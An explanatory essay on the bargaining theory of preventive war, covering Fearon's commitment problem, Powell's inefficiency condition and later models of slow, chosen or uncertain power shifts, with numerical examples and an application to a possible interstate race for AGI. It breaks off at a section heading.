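# Bargaining Theory of Preventive War and Its Application to AGI

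## What preventive war is and why bargaining should avoid war

Preventive war is war that a state starts now to avoid bargaining or fighting later from a weaker position. Historians have found this motive in wars spanning nearly three thousand years. Since the 1990s, political scientists have mostly studied preventive war through the bargaining theory of war, in which two states go to war when they fail to reach a settlement that would have left both better off. More recently, some have used the theory to ask whether a state might attack a rival that seemed close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

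Political scientist Jack Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war narrowly, as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. The logic of such a war is "better now than later", and the immediate dispute matters less than the underlying shift in power. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fairly clear example. Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base on the Chinese coast. Each project would make Russia harder to resist in East Asia, and Japan's leaders chose to fight before the work was complete.

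A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike and wants the advantage of striking first. Textbooks usually cite Israel's air attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967, which came after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Levy adds that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war in the short term to avoid the risk of fighting later on worse terms.

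Politicians often blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. The Bush administration spoke of preemption before it invaded Iraq in 2003, but nobody expected an imminent Iraqi attack on the United States. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, classifies the invasion as preventive because it aimed to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons later.

Levy knows of no war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, so "preventive war" here is best read as shorthand for a war in which that motive was the main cause. He also cautions that many states have not attacked a rising rival. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, or later China, from getting nuclear weapons. A theory of preventive war has to account for these cases too.

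### Fearon's puzzle

The usual explanation of preventive war is that a state foresees decline and fights while it can still win. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this explanation is incomplete. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still relatively weak, so it has strong reason to offer concessions, now and in the future, that would make its rival prefer peace. A complete explanation must also show why such concessions fail to prevent war.

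Fearon's question applies to war in general. War kills people and destroys property, and both sides know this beforehand. The two states could have agreed at the start to whatever division of territory or influence the war produced, and avoided the losses from fighting. So an explanation of war between rational states has to show what stopped them from finding such a deal or keeping it. Fearon did not claim that real leaders are always rational or that they suffer the losses from the wars they order. He argued that theorists cannot say how much irrationality or domestic politics matters until they know whether rational leaders would fight too.

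Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each. If they fight, the winner takes it all. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war costs each side 10.

War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will therefore accept any peaceful split that gives it more than 50, and B will accept any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war, here those that give A between 50 and 70.

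In general, if the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability $p$, and the costs of war are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the range runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which in the example is 20, the amount that a war would destroy. Lower costs narrow the range, but it does not vanish as long as fighting costs anything.

Two sides can both expect to profit from a war and still do better by settling. In the example, A expects to come out 50 ahead and B 30 ahead, which adds up to only 80 of the 100 they could divide without fighting. *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2005), gives another example. Two states dispute land worth 10 billion dollars. One has a 65 per cent chance of winning at a cost of 2 billion, and the other has a 35 per cent chance at a cost of 1 billion. War is worth 4.5 billion to the first and 2.5 billion to the second, which leaves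 3 billion for them to share if they settle.

The costs in these calculations are relative to the stake. A cost of 10 means that the war would hurt a state as much as losing a tenth of what it is fighting over. The same number of deaths could therefore be a small cost in a war for national survival and a prohibitive one in a dispute over fishing rights.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the states must not prefer an even chance of winning all or nothing to getting half the stake for certain, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the stake must be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the bargaining range.

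### Why the bargain can fail

The third assumption suggests an obvious explanation for war, which is that some things may be impossible to split. Slantchev changes his example so that nearly all the land's value lies in an oil well worth 8 billion dollars and a river worth 2 billion. The state that gets only the river would do better by fighting, so no border would satisfy both.

Fearon accepts that indivisible issues could in principle cause war, but he gives this explanation less weight than his others because states have many ways to reach a deal. They can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also link one dispute to another, alternate control, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. In Slantchev's example, the state that takes the oil could give the other the river and a tenth of the oil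 profits. One state would then get 2.8 billion dollars and the other 7.2 billion, more than either expects from war. When leaders reject such arrangements, Fearon thinks the reason is usually domestic politics or some other obstacle to a deal, rather than the nature of the disputed thing. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but no one at the time would have accepted that. Slantchev adds that a government may call something indivisible as a tactic, hoping the other side will give way.

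That leaves two explanations that Fearon regards as fully convincing.

One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. States know things about their own armies and their own willingness to fight that their rivals do not. Suppose that B, in the example above, believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, while A still believes the same of itself. Each now demands at least 50, so the bargaining range has shrunk to a single point. If B becomes any more confident, there is no range left. The two sides could solve this by sharing what they know, but each gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong and determined, so each discounts what the other says. A strong state can try to prove its strength by doing something a weak one would not dare to do, such as mobilizing troops, but this itself risks war.

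The war of 1904 also involved an information problem. Fearon reports that Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not usefully reveal this, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed account of how Japan meant to win would have helped them prevent it. A war can therefore have both a preventive motive and an information problem behind it, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much the preventive motive contributed to any given war.

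The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both states agree on the odds of winning, fully understand each other's aims and want to avoid the costs of fighting.

Preemptive attack, in its purest form, is a commitment problem caused by the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the running example, suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and only 45 per cent if B does. A now needs more than 65 to make waiting worthwhile, and B, whose chance is 55 per cent if it strikes first, needs more than 45. Together they need more than 110. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful splits to an ordinary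 war, but at every one of those splits at least one side would do better by launching a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced a case this extreme. More commonly, he thinks, the advantage of striking first narrows the range of splits both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

### Why a promise may not hold

In preventive war, the temptation to break the deal comes later, after power has shifted. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and both sides expect this to rise to 80 per cent in a few years, with the costs of war unchanged.

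| | A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| After the shift | 80% | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

The two states could agree today that A will permanently have 60 and B will have 40, which both prefer to fighting now. Once A has grown stronger, though, it could get 70 by war, so it will have no reason to keep accepting 60 and can demand a new division. B will then give up almost everything before it resists, because it can expect only 10 from fighting. Even if A made its promise sincerely, B can foresee that A will want to break it and will value it accordingly. Kocher makes the general point that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know that it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

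Courts routinely solve this kind of problem inside a country. A borrower has a motive to break the promise to repay once the money is in hand, but people still lend because a court can make the borrower pay. States have no such court above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements, not disorder. Writers before Fearon often named anarchy as a cause of war because nothing exists to prevent one. Fearon found this too loose, since the freedom to fight does not explain why anyone would choose something so destructive. He argued that anarchy matters specifically when a state will have a reason to break a bargain and no one can hold it to its word.

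Other states can punish a state that breaks a treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions ostracism and worse prospects for trade and military cooperation, but considers them only a slight deterrent. These penalties are also likely to be weakest in the case that matters most here, because a state that has just become much stronger has less need of other countries' goodwill.

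In Fearon's version, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil. No assurance from Saddam Hussein about how he would use that leverage could have removed it. This is why the definition of preventive war at the start includes bargaining later from a weaker position as well as fighting.

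Sometimes the concession itself causes the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Losing the islands would have hurt Finland far less than a war. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the better position to press for more, and no agreement he signed would have stopped him. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon claims only that the commitment problem may have led or contributed to the war.

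A declining state does not always gain by fighting. War has costs, peace brings benefits before the shift, and the rising state can offer generous terms while it is weak or give up part of the source of its new strength. Whether war is better for the declining state than peace depends on how large the coming shift is compared with the costs of fighting, and on how much the state cares about the future.

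### The question about AGI

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, and some people expect the first country to have it to gain an enormous lead over the rest. In the strongest version of this view, that country would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), following a forthcoming work by Coates, defines this as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but they point out that a rival government might fear it anyway and act on that fear.

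In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI development could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Fearon joined Kreps, Brundage and others in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned on competition between the leading AI powers, chiefly the United States and China. Writers disagree widely about how great the danger is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and Dan Hendrycks, who has argued that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, at the high end.

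In the example's terms, A is the country that leads in AI and B is its rival. The questions are whether B would have good reason to expect a shift in power large, fast and lasting enough to be worth a war, and whether A could make any promise of restraint that B would still believe after the shift.

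## When a coming shift in power makes war rational

If B cannot trust a deal, that alone does not make war rational, because A can still offer B generous terms while A is weak. Fearon worked out when even the most generous terms A can offer are too little to prevent war, using a model in which the two states face each other year after year.

### Fearon's condition

Suppose the disputed thing now yields a benefit of 1 every year forever. Each year A announces how much of that year's benefit it will take, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole benefit from then on. A would win a war in the first year with probability $p_1$ and a war in any later year with the higher probability $p_2$, and both states know this from the start. War costs B a one-time amount $c$.

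Both states value future benefits less than present ones, multiplying a benefit's value by a discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. At $d = 0.9$, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and the same benefit in two years is worth 0.81. A benefit of 1 every year, starting this year, is worth $1/(1-d)$ today, or 10 when $d = 0.9$.

If B fights in the first year, it wins everything with probability $1 - p_1$, so war is worth

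$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-d} - c$$

B can also wait and fight later, but by then its chance of winning will have dropped to $1 - p_2$. A knows this, so from the second year on it will take as much as it can without provoking a war, leaving B with what B could get by fighting at the new odds. Each year A takes $p_2 + c(1-d)$ and B keeps the rest.

The best peace B can hope for therefore has two parts. In the first year A may take nothing at all, so B gets 1. After that B gets the equivalent of a war at the worse odds, discounted because it starts a year from now. B prefers to fight at once if

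$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-d} - c \;>\; 1 + d\left(\frac{1-p_2}{1-d} - c\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-d$ and collecting terms gives the condition in Fearon's article:

$$d\,p_2 - p_1 > c(1-d)^2$$

The left side is the rise in A's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted slightly because it lies in the future. The right side is B's cost of war, scaled down because B bears it once but receives the benefit every year.

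Suppose $d = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, and A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 in the second year. War in the first year is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, A will take 0.9 of the benefit every year from the second year on and leave B 0.1. A stream of 0.1 a year is worth 1, or 0.9 if it starts a year from now. Even if A takes nothing in the first year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B, which is less than 4, so B fights.

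Now suppose A's chance will rise only to 0.55. From the second year on, A will leave B 0.35 a year, which is worth 3.15 today. If A takes nothing in the first year, B's total is 4.15, and B prefers peace. A could even take 0.15 that year and B would still be no worse off than in a war.

| A's later chance of winning | A's yearly take after the shift | B's yearly share after the shift | Best peace for B | War now for B |
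|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 4.15 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.70 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 4 |

The threshold for war is just below 57 per cent. A rise of seven percentage points is enough to cross it here, partly because the war's cost of 1 is only a tenth of the benefit's total value over all the years.

War is a bad result for A too. If it also costs A 1, each state gets 4 from a war over something worth 10. In the 80 per cent case, B would accept a deal that gave it the whole benefit in the first year and a third of it every year after that. A would gladly accept too, because the remaining two thirds would be worth 6 to it. But once A has grown stronger, it can take nine tenths a year without B going to war, so B has no reason to believe A's promise of a third.

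This year's benefit is the only thing A can give B that it can't take back later. Anything more has to come out of later years, when A will be strong enough to refuse. So the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning a war rose from 50 to 80 per cent at five points a year, peace would hold in this example, because each year's benefit would be enough to compensate B for the power it lost that year.

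A rising state that understands this may choose to limit its rise. With the numbers above, A gets 4 from the war that its rise to 80 per cent provokes. If A could stop at 56 per cent, B would accept peace and A would get 6. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one great power gained territory, the others expected matching gains, and by allowing them the first power gave its rivals less reason to attack. This remedy requires a source of strength that a state can reliably hand over or give up, such as land.

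### When war costs more than the stake

Fearon's formula implicitly assumes that A's later demand, $p_2 + c(1-d)$, is at most 1, the whole benefit. If war is costly enough, the demand exceeds 1 and the formula gives wrong answers.

If $c$ is 20 and the rise is still from 50 to 80 per cent, the left side of the condition is 0.22 and the right side is 0.20, so the formula predicts war. But this result assumes that A will take 2.8 times the benefit every year, which is impossible, since the most A can take in this model is all of it. War is worth 5 − 20 = −15 to B, and giving up the whole benefit for ever is worth 0, so B would give it up rather than fight.

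With the demand properly capped, B fights in this example only if war costs it less than 4. If war costs more, A can keep the peace by taking nothing in the first year, even though B knows it will get nothing afterwards. A war that brought nuclear retaliation would presumably cost far more than 4.

A declining state might still choose such a war if it expected to lose more than the disputed benefit by submitting. The model excludes this possibility because its worst peace leaves B with zero. Suppose instead that B expects A, once dominant, to inflict a loss of 20 on it next year, perhaps by ending its independence, when B can no longer resist. Peace would be worth at most 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 to B, and war would be worth −15, so B would fight.

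That result depends on the assumption that losing the war would spare B the catastrophe. If defeat brings the same loss of 20, B faces it with probability one half, which lowers the value of war by another 9, to −24. B then does better to submit unless the feared loss exceeds about 36. The result also depends on whether B could still resist next year. If it could, it would rather fight then, at a value of −18, than accept a loss of 20. Waiting would be worth −15.2, almost the same as attacking now. A state that keeps its ability to fight back therefore has much less reason to attack early, even when it expects the worst of its rival.

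### Powell's inefficiency condition

Fearon's result comes from one particular game, but the political scientist Robert Powell (2004) showed in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that the same problem arises in models of quite different conflicts. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups, a poor majority governs and would like to buy off a rich elite by keeping taxes low. The elite can credibly threaten a coup only during a recession. Once the economy recovers, the majority can raise taxes again, so the elite stages its coup before then. Fearon explained some long civil wars in a similar way. Rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because they do not expect it to keep its concessions after it recovers.

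In all these cases, two sides divide a recurring benefit, and neither can commit to a future division. Each can use force to secure a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. Powell's condition compares how fast one side's position is improving with how much the two sides preserve by avoiding force.

To state it, let a side's guaranteed payoff be the most it can be sure of getting whatever the other side does (game theorists say "minmax payoff"). In a dispute between states this is usually the value of going to war. Write $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the guaranteed payoffs and $S$ for everything there is to divide from now on. Bargaining must fail if

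$$d\,G_A(\text{next year}) - G_A(\text{now}) \;>\; S - [G_A(\text{now}) + G_B(\text{now})]$$

The left side is the rise in A's guaranteed payoff, and the right side is the surplus that peace saves. Powell proved that if this condition holds at some point along every peaceful path, the game has no peaceful equilibrium, meaning that under any pair of peaceful strategies, at least one side would gain by abandoning its own.

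In the 80 per cent example, with a war that costs each state 1, A's guaranteed payoff is 4 today and 7 next year. The rise is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3. The states can share 10 in peace or secure 4 each by fighting, so the surplus is 2. The rise is larger than the surplus, so war follows.

If A's chance rises only to 60 per cent, the rise is 0.5, and Powell's condition fails although Fearon's holds. The conditions differ in who gets the surplus that peace saves after the shift. In Fearon's game A gets all of it, because A makes every demand. Powell asks whether B would fight even if B could keep all of it. With these numbers, B would do so only if A's chance rose to about 77 per cent.

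So in this example, a rise of less than 7 points never leads to war and a rise of more than 27 points always does. In between, the outcome depends on the terms B expects to get as the weaker party. B fights if it expects A to dictate them and waits if it expects to bargain well. This expectation is separate from the military balance and would be easy to overlook when judging whether a real shift in power was dangerous.

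The cost of war makes a difference too, and so does the way a theorist represents it. In Fearon's version B pays once. If the states are extremely patient, a single payment counts for almost nothing against an endless stream of benefits, and the condition shrinks to $p_2 > p_1$, so that any rise at all causes war. This looks more like a quirk of the set-up than a fact about states. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, published in 2006, points out the same quirk in another of Fearon's models and prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed share of the benefit in every later year. Call that share $k$ and the rise in A's chance of winning $\Delta$. For very patient states, war follows if

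$$\Delta(1-k) > k$$

If war destroys a tenth of the benefit, the coming rise in A's chance of winning must exceed 11 percentage points to make war rational. If war destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough, since A's chance of winning cannot go up by more than 100 points.

### One mechanism behind three kinds of war

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism produces preventive war, preemptive attack and war over the sources of power, which Fearon had treated as three separate commitment problems.

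Powell shows that preemption follows from his general condition if one counts the decision to hold back as a shift in power towards the other side. The armies are the same today and tomorrow, but if striking first is an advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first instead. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, A risks 30 points of its chance of winning by waiting, while peace saves only 20.

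Concessions can also shift power, as Finland feared when Stalin asked for its islands. Fearon found in later work that such concessions need not end in war, even if they lead to further demands. If each slice of territory makes A only slightly stronger, A keeps asking for a little more, B keeps finding it just worth conceding, and the two never fight. War becomes possible when a single concession produces a jump in A's strength, as control of a mountain pass or a river crossing might.

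Powell found that the size of jump needed for war depends on which state makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them and both states are patient enough, a jump of any size is enough. If the satisfied state makes them, it keeps the surplus from peace and so has more reason to avoid war. The jump must then be at least $k/(1-k)$, the same threshold as for preventive war. Powell considers jumps that large less plausible.

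He makes a related point about things that states cannot divide. Suppose A and B both want a holy city and neither will share it. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the fighting. But the loser could attack anyway. On this view, indivisible issues cause war only because states cannot commit to accepting the result, which is a stronger claim than Fearon's.

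#### The cost of deterrence

Powell distinguishes one cause of war from the others because it does not require a shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of maintaining armies. A state that wants to deter an attack has to pay for its forces every year, and it may decide that one war would be cheaper than arming forever.

He quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

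In Powell's model, if both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than the two spend on arms each year. If they spend 8 per cent between them and a war would permanently destroy 5 per cent, peace uses up more of their resources than war would. The two could agree to disarm, but neither could trust the other to do it, so this is still a commitment problem. Eisenhower's case also shows how easily this motive mixes with fear of a rival's growing power. He was considering the cost of deterrence while Soviet nuclear strength was still growing, and a war begun for either reason would have looked much the same to outsiders.

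### The conditions

For a shift in power to make war rational, several things have to be true at once.

- The shift must be large compared with what peace saves. The cheaper the war, the smaller the shift that will do.
- It must be fast. What counts is how much power changes before the rising state has finished paying for it. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, adds that the sum available today can itself vary. In a bad year there is less to hand over and war is more likely, while a rising state that can borrow or get help from a third country has more to offer.
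- War must be worth more to the declining state than giving in. This fails when war costs more than the stake, unless the declining state expects giving in to be a catastrophe in its own right.
- The declining state must care enough about the future. If next year counted only half as much as this one, so that $d = 0.5$, B's war in the 80 per cent example would be worth 0 and A could keep the peace with almost any offer.
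- The declining state must see the shift coming. B's forecast is what drives its decision, whether or not the forecast is right. If B expects A to reach 80 per cent and A knows it will reach only 55, A may offer terms that it thinks generous and B may attack anyway.
- Nobody can make the promise binding. A cannot tie its own hands and no outside power will do it for A. Fearon notes that B has a parallel problem. If B could commit itself to fighting next year rather than giving way to larger demands, A would gain nothing by making them, and B would have no need to attack now. But next year, with its odds worse, B will prefer to give way.

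The last condition is the one that makes this a theory about commitment. Without it, the other five would only make A's concessions expensive.

### What a model can and cannot prove

Fearon and Powell proved that a shift in power can lead two rational, well-informed states to war. Before that, someone could reasonably have argued that preventive war always involves a mistake. The proof doesn't establish how often states have been in this position.

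It also does not show that well-informed states fight only because of a shift in power. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, found that two fully informed states can fight even when peace is also an equilibrium and war benefits neither. So a war between states that seem to understand each other well is, on its own, weak evidence that one of them feared decline.

Powell has a historical argument for taking commitment problems seriously. In the standard models of war through lack of information, a state that knew what its rival would settle for would always rather concede it than fight. He thinks these models do not fit 1939. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted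 to annex land in the East. Powell admits that his argument depends on a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had known everything, which historians cannot check directly.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) raises a more serious objection, arguing that the explanation is incomplete because it does not say how fighting solves the commitment problem. Fearon's model assumes that war solves it, since the winner takes the whole benefit forever and the loser never recovers, but real victories are often less final.

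In the running example, whether B should fight depends on how long its victory would last. Suppose that if B wins, it enjoys the whole benefit until A rebuilds its strength, after which B gets the same 0.1 a year as if there had been no war. If B loses, it gets nothing. A victory that lasts seven years makes war worth about 1.85 to B, slightly less than the 1.9 it could get in peace. At eight years, war is just worth it. Against a rival that could recover in three or four years, B should not fight, even though all the other numbers in the example make war attractive.

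The hardest question for the theory is whether power ever shifts fast enough to cause war. In his 2004 article, Powell recalls his earlier view that differences in economic growth move the military balance too slowly to cause war in this way, but he adds that it is extremely hard to put realistic numbers into such simple models. In the later chapter, he adds that states that see themselves losing ground can make up part of the loss by spending more on arms, so a large economic shock may not become a large shift in power. He suggests that the balance could move much faster if a third country changed sides.

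The strongest statistical evidence Powell could find came from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives with a weak hold on a legislature were more likely than secure ones to propose letting governors veto single spending items, apparently to protect their policies from their successors. The mechanism is plausible there because control can pass from one party to another overnight when a few seats change hands. Powell saw no obvious equivalent where such institutions don't exist, and he left open how important shifting power would prove to be as a cause of conflict.

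## Models in which the shift is slow, uncertain or chosen

Powell doubted that power often shifts fast enough to cause war. This doubt is hard to answer with Fearon's game, because in it the whole shift happens between one year and the next, with certainty, and nobody can influence it. Real states grow over decades and choose how much to arm, and their rivals often have to guess what they are doing. Several theorists have since added one or more of these features to the model, and their answers differ considerably.

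### Slow shifts that keep going

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) models shifts in power that continue for many years. Krainin found that a slow shift can also cause war if it persists, and that the war may begin after the shift has started.

For example, suppose everything the two states will ever divide is worth 100 today, and war costs each side a tenth of the value remaining when they fight. Each year counts 97 per cent as much as the one before. A's chance of winning rises by five points a year for eight years, from 50 to 90 per cent. War now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B.

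Suppose A makes its most generous offer and takes nothing until it has finished rising. B then gets all the benefits of the first eight years, which are worth 21.6 today. The later years are worth the other 78.4, but by then A can secure 80 per cent of them by fighting, so B can hope for at most a fifth, or 15.7. B's total is 37.3, less than the 40 it expects from fighting now, so it fights at once. If A's chance of winning rose only once, by five points, the same calculation would give B as much as 56, and peace would be easy. No single year's shift would cause war on its own, but B's losses add up, and A can compensate B only with benefits from the years before A becomes strong.

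The same reasoning explains why a declining state may not attack at the first sign of decline. If A will grow slowly for twenty years and quickly after that, B has little reason to fight today, because it discounts losses that far off. B does better to enjoy the peace and fight shortly before the rapid growth begins, even though A will have gained some ground by then.

This answers part of Powell's doubt, since economic growth can produce shifts of this kind. It also requires more of the declining state, which must care a great deal about the distant future and forecast its rival's growth many years ahead.

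### When a state chooses to arm

In Krainin's model, A does not choose whether to grow. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government can decide to make or not. A shift that results from a state's own choice is called an endogenous power shift.

In their model, A decides whether to pay for a weapons programme that will make it stronger later. B may or may not detect the programme, and then either attacks or keeps bargaining. If B sees A's decision clearly, there is no war.

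In the earlier example, next year counts 90 per cent as much as this year, the whole benefit is worth 10 and war costs each side 1. Suppose the two states now share the benefit equally, 5 each, and A could build a weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. B would rather fight, for 4, than accept the peace that would follow, so it would attack if it saw A building the weapon. A would then get 4, less the cost of the weapon, instead of the 5 it gets by doing nothing, so it does not build. If the weapon would make only a small difference, B would not fight over it, and A could build it safely. Neither state attacks in either case. A larger shift also makes B's threat easier to believe, which is nearly the opposite of what Fearon's model suggests about large shifts.

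Now suppose B cannot see whether A is arming. If A is arming and B waits, B gets half the benefit this year and a tenth of it every year afterwards, which is worth 1.4. If A is not arming and B waits, B gets 5. Attacking is worth 4 to B either way. B should therefore attack whenever it thinks the chance that A is arming is above about 28 per cent.

The only stable outcome is one in which A sometimes arms and B sometimes attacks. If B never attacked without proof, A would arm, because an undetected weapon would raise its payoff from 5 to 8.6 before costs. If B always attacked, A would gain nothing by arming, so B would have no reason to attack. When B has no evidence about whether A is arming, A arms 28 per cent of the time in this example, so 72 per cent of B's attacks hit a state that was not arming. In these mistaken preventive wars, B attacks to stop a shift in power that was not coming,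 though its reasoning is sound given what it knows.

Making war easier for B makes mistaken attacks more likely. If war costs B half as much, it should attack at a suspicion of about 16 per cent, and then 84 per cent of its attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, in general terms, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the target was not arming.

#### Iraq in 2003

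Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the invasion of Iraq. Their title, "Known Unknowns", borrows a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used in 2002 when a reporter asked him about evidence against Iraq. On their reading, American leaders thought that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would shift power a great deal and that a war to prevent one would cost fairly little. They argue that these leaders also could not be sure that Iraq had no nuclear programme, so ambiguous evidence was enough to lead them to war. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived programme, but this could not prove that none existed. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

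This reading explains how a strong state could attack a much weaker one on poor evidence without acting irrationally, but it doesn't establish that this is what happened. The model takes B's suspicion as given, whereas critics of the Bush administration say that it wanted the war for other reasons and overstated the evidence. The administration would have given a high estimate of the danger in either case.

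*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2008) offers one explanation of why a state with nothing to hide might not do everything possible to show it. A weak state that refuses inspections can get some of the protection of weapons without building any, because its enemies have to allow for the possibility that it has them. In Iraq's case, Saddam Hussein may have been most concerned with deterring Iran.

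### When nobody knows how close the weapon is

In many real cases the rival knows that a weapons programme exists. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that the United States knew about the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt about Israel's, long before either succeeded, but both were uncertain how far the programmes had progressed.

Bas and Coe's model keeps the familiar bargaining over a yearly benefit, but each year a state may also obtain a new military technology, with a probability that neither state can influence. A state that has the technology alone is stronger until the other side gets it too. Bas and Coe find that a state is more likely to fight to stop its rival from getting the technology when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and durable.

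In the running example, each year there is some chance that A obtains a weapon that will raise its probability of winning from 50 to 80 per cent from the next year on. If that happens, B's future is worth 1 from then on; otherwise, B can still fight next year for a payoff of 4. The table shows how A's chance of obtaining the weapon affects the share of this year's benefit that B must receive to be willing to wait.

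| Chance that A gets the weapon by next year | Share B needs this year to stay at peace |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 1.08, more than there is |

A can offer B enough to prevent an attack as long as the yearly chance that A gets the weapon stays below about 22 per cent. Above that, B attacks. If the chance started at 5 per cent and rose by five percentage points a year, B would wait four years and attack in the fifth, unless A already had the weapon. The probability that A would have it by then is 42 per cent.

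In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state can choose to invest in a nuclear programme, and its rival can observe the programme only imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. It has to attack before the weapon exists, because a state that has acquired the weapon gets better terms and no war follows, as Bas and Coe prove in an appendix. The programme advances at random times, and the rival also learns of its progress at random times. Some programmes therefore succeed before anyone expects it, while others set off a crisis or are attacked when they are further from success than the rival believes.

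Whether a state attacks therefore depends mostly on how close it thinks its rival is to getting the weapon. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and suggested dropping one on Stalin. The United States was then the only country with the bomb and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to copy it. Truman did not use force to stop the Soviets, and they tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe think he held back partly because American leaders expected the Soviets to take much longer. Some historians emphasize moral objections or the poor state of American forces after the war, and these explanations can all be partly true.

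Slowing a programme can also make it safer to pursue. In the table, sabotage that cut the yearly chance from 25 to 15 per cent would remove B's reason to attack, so A could carry on. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to launch preventive attacks among the measures that, on this theory, may discourage some states and encourage others.

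#### Fear of a later war

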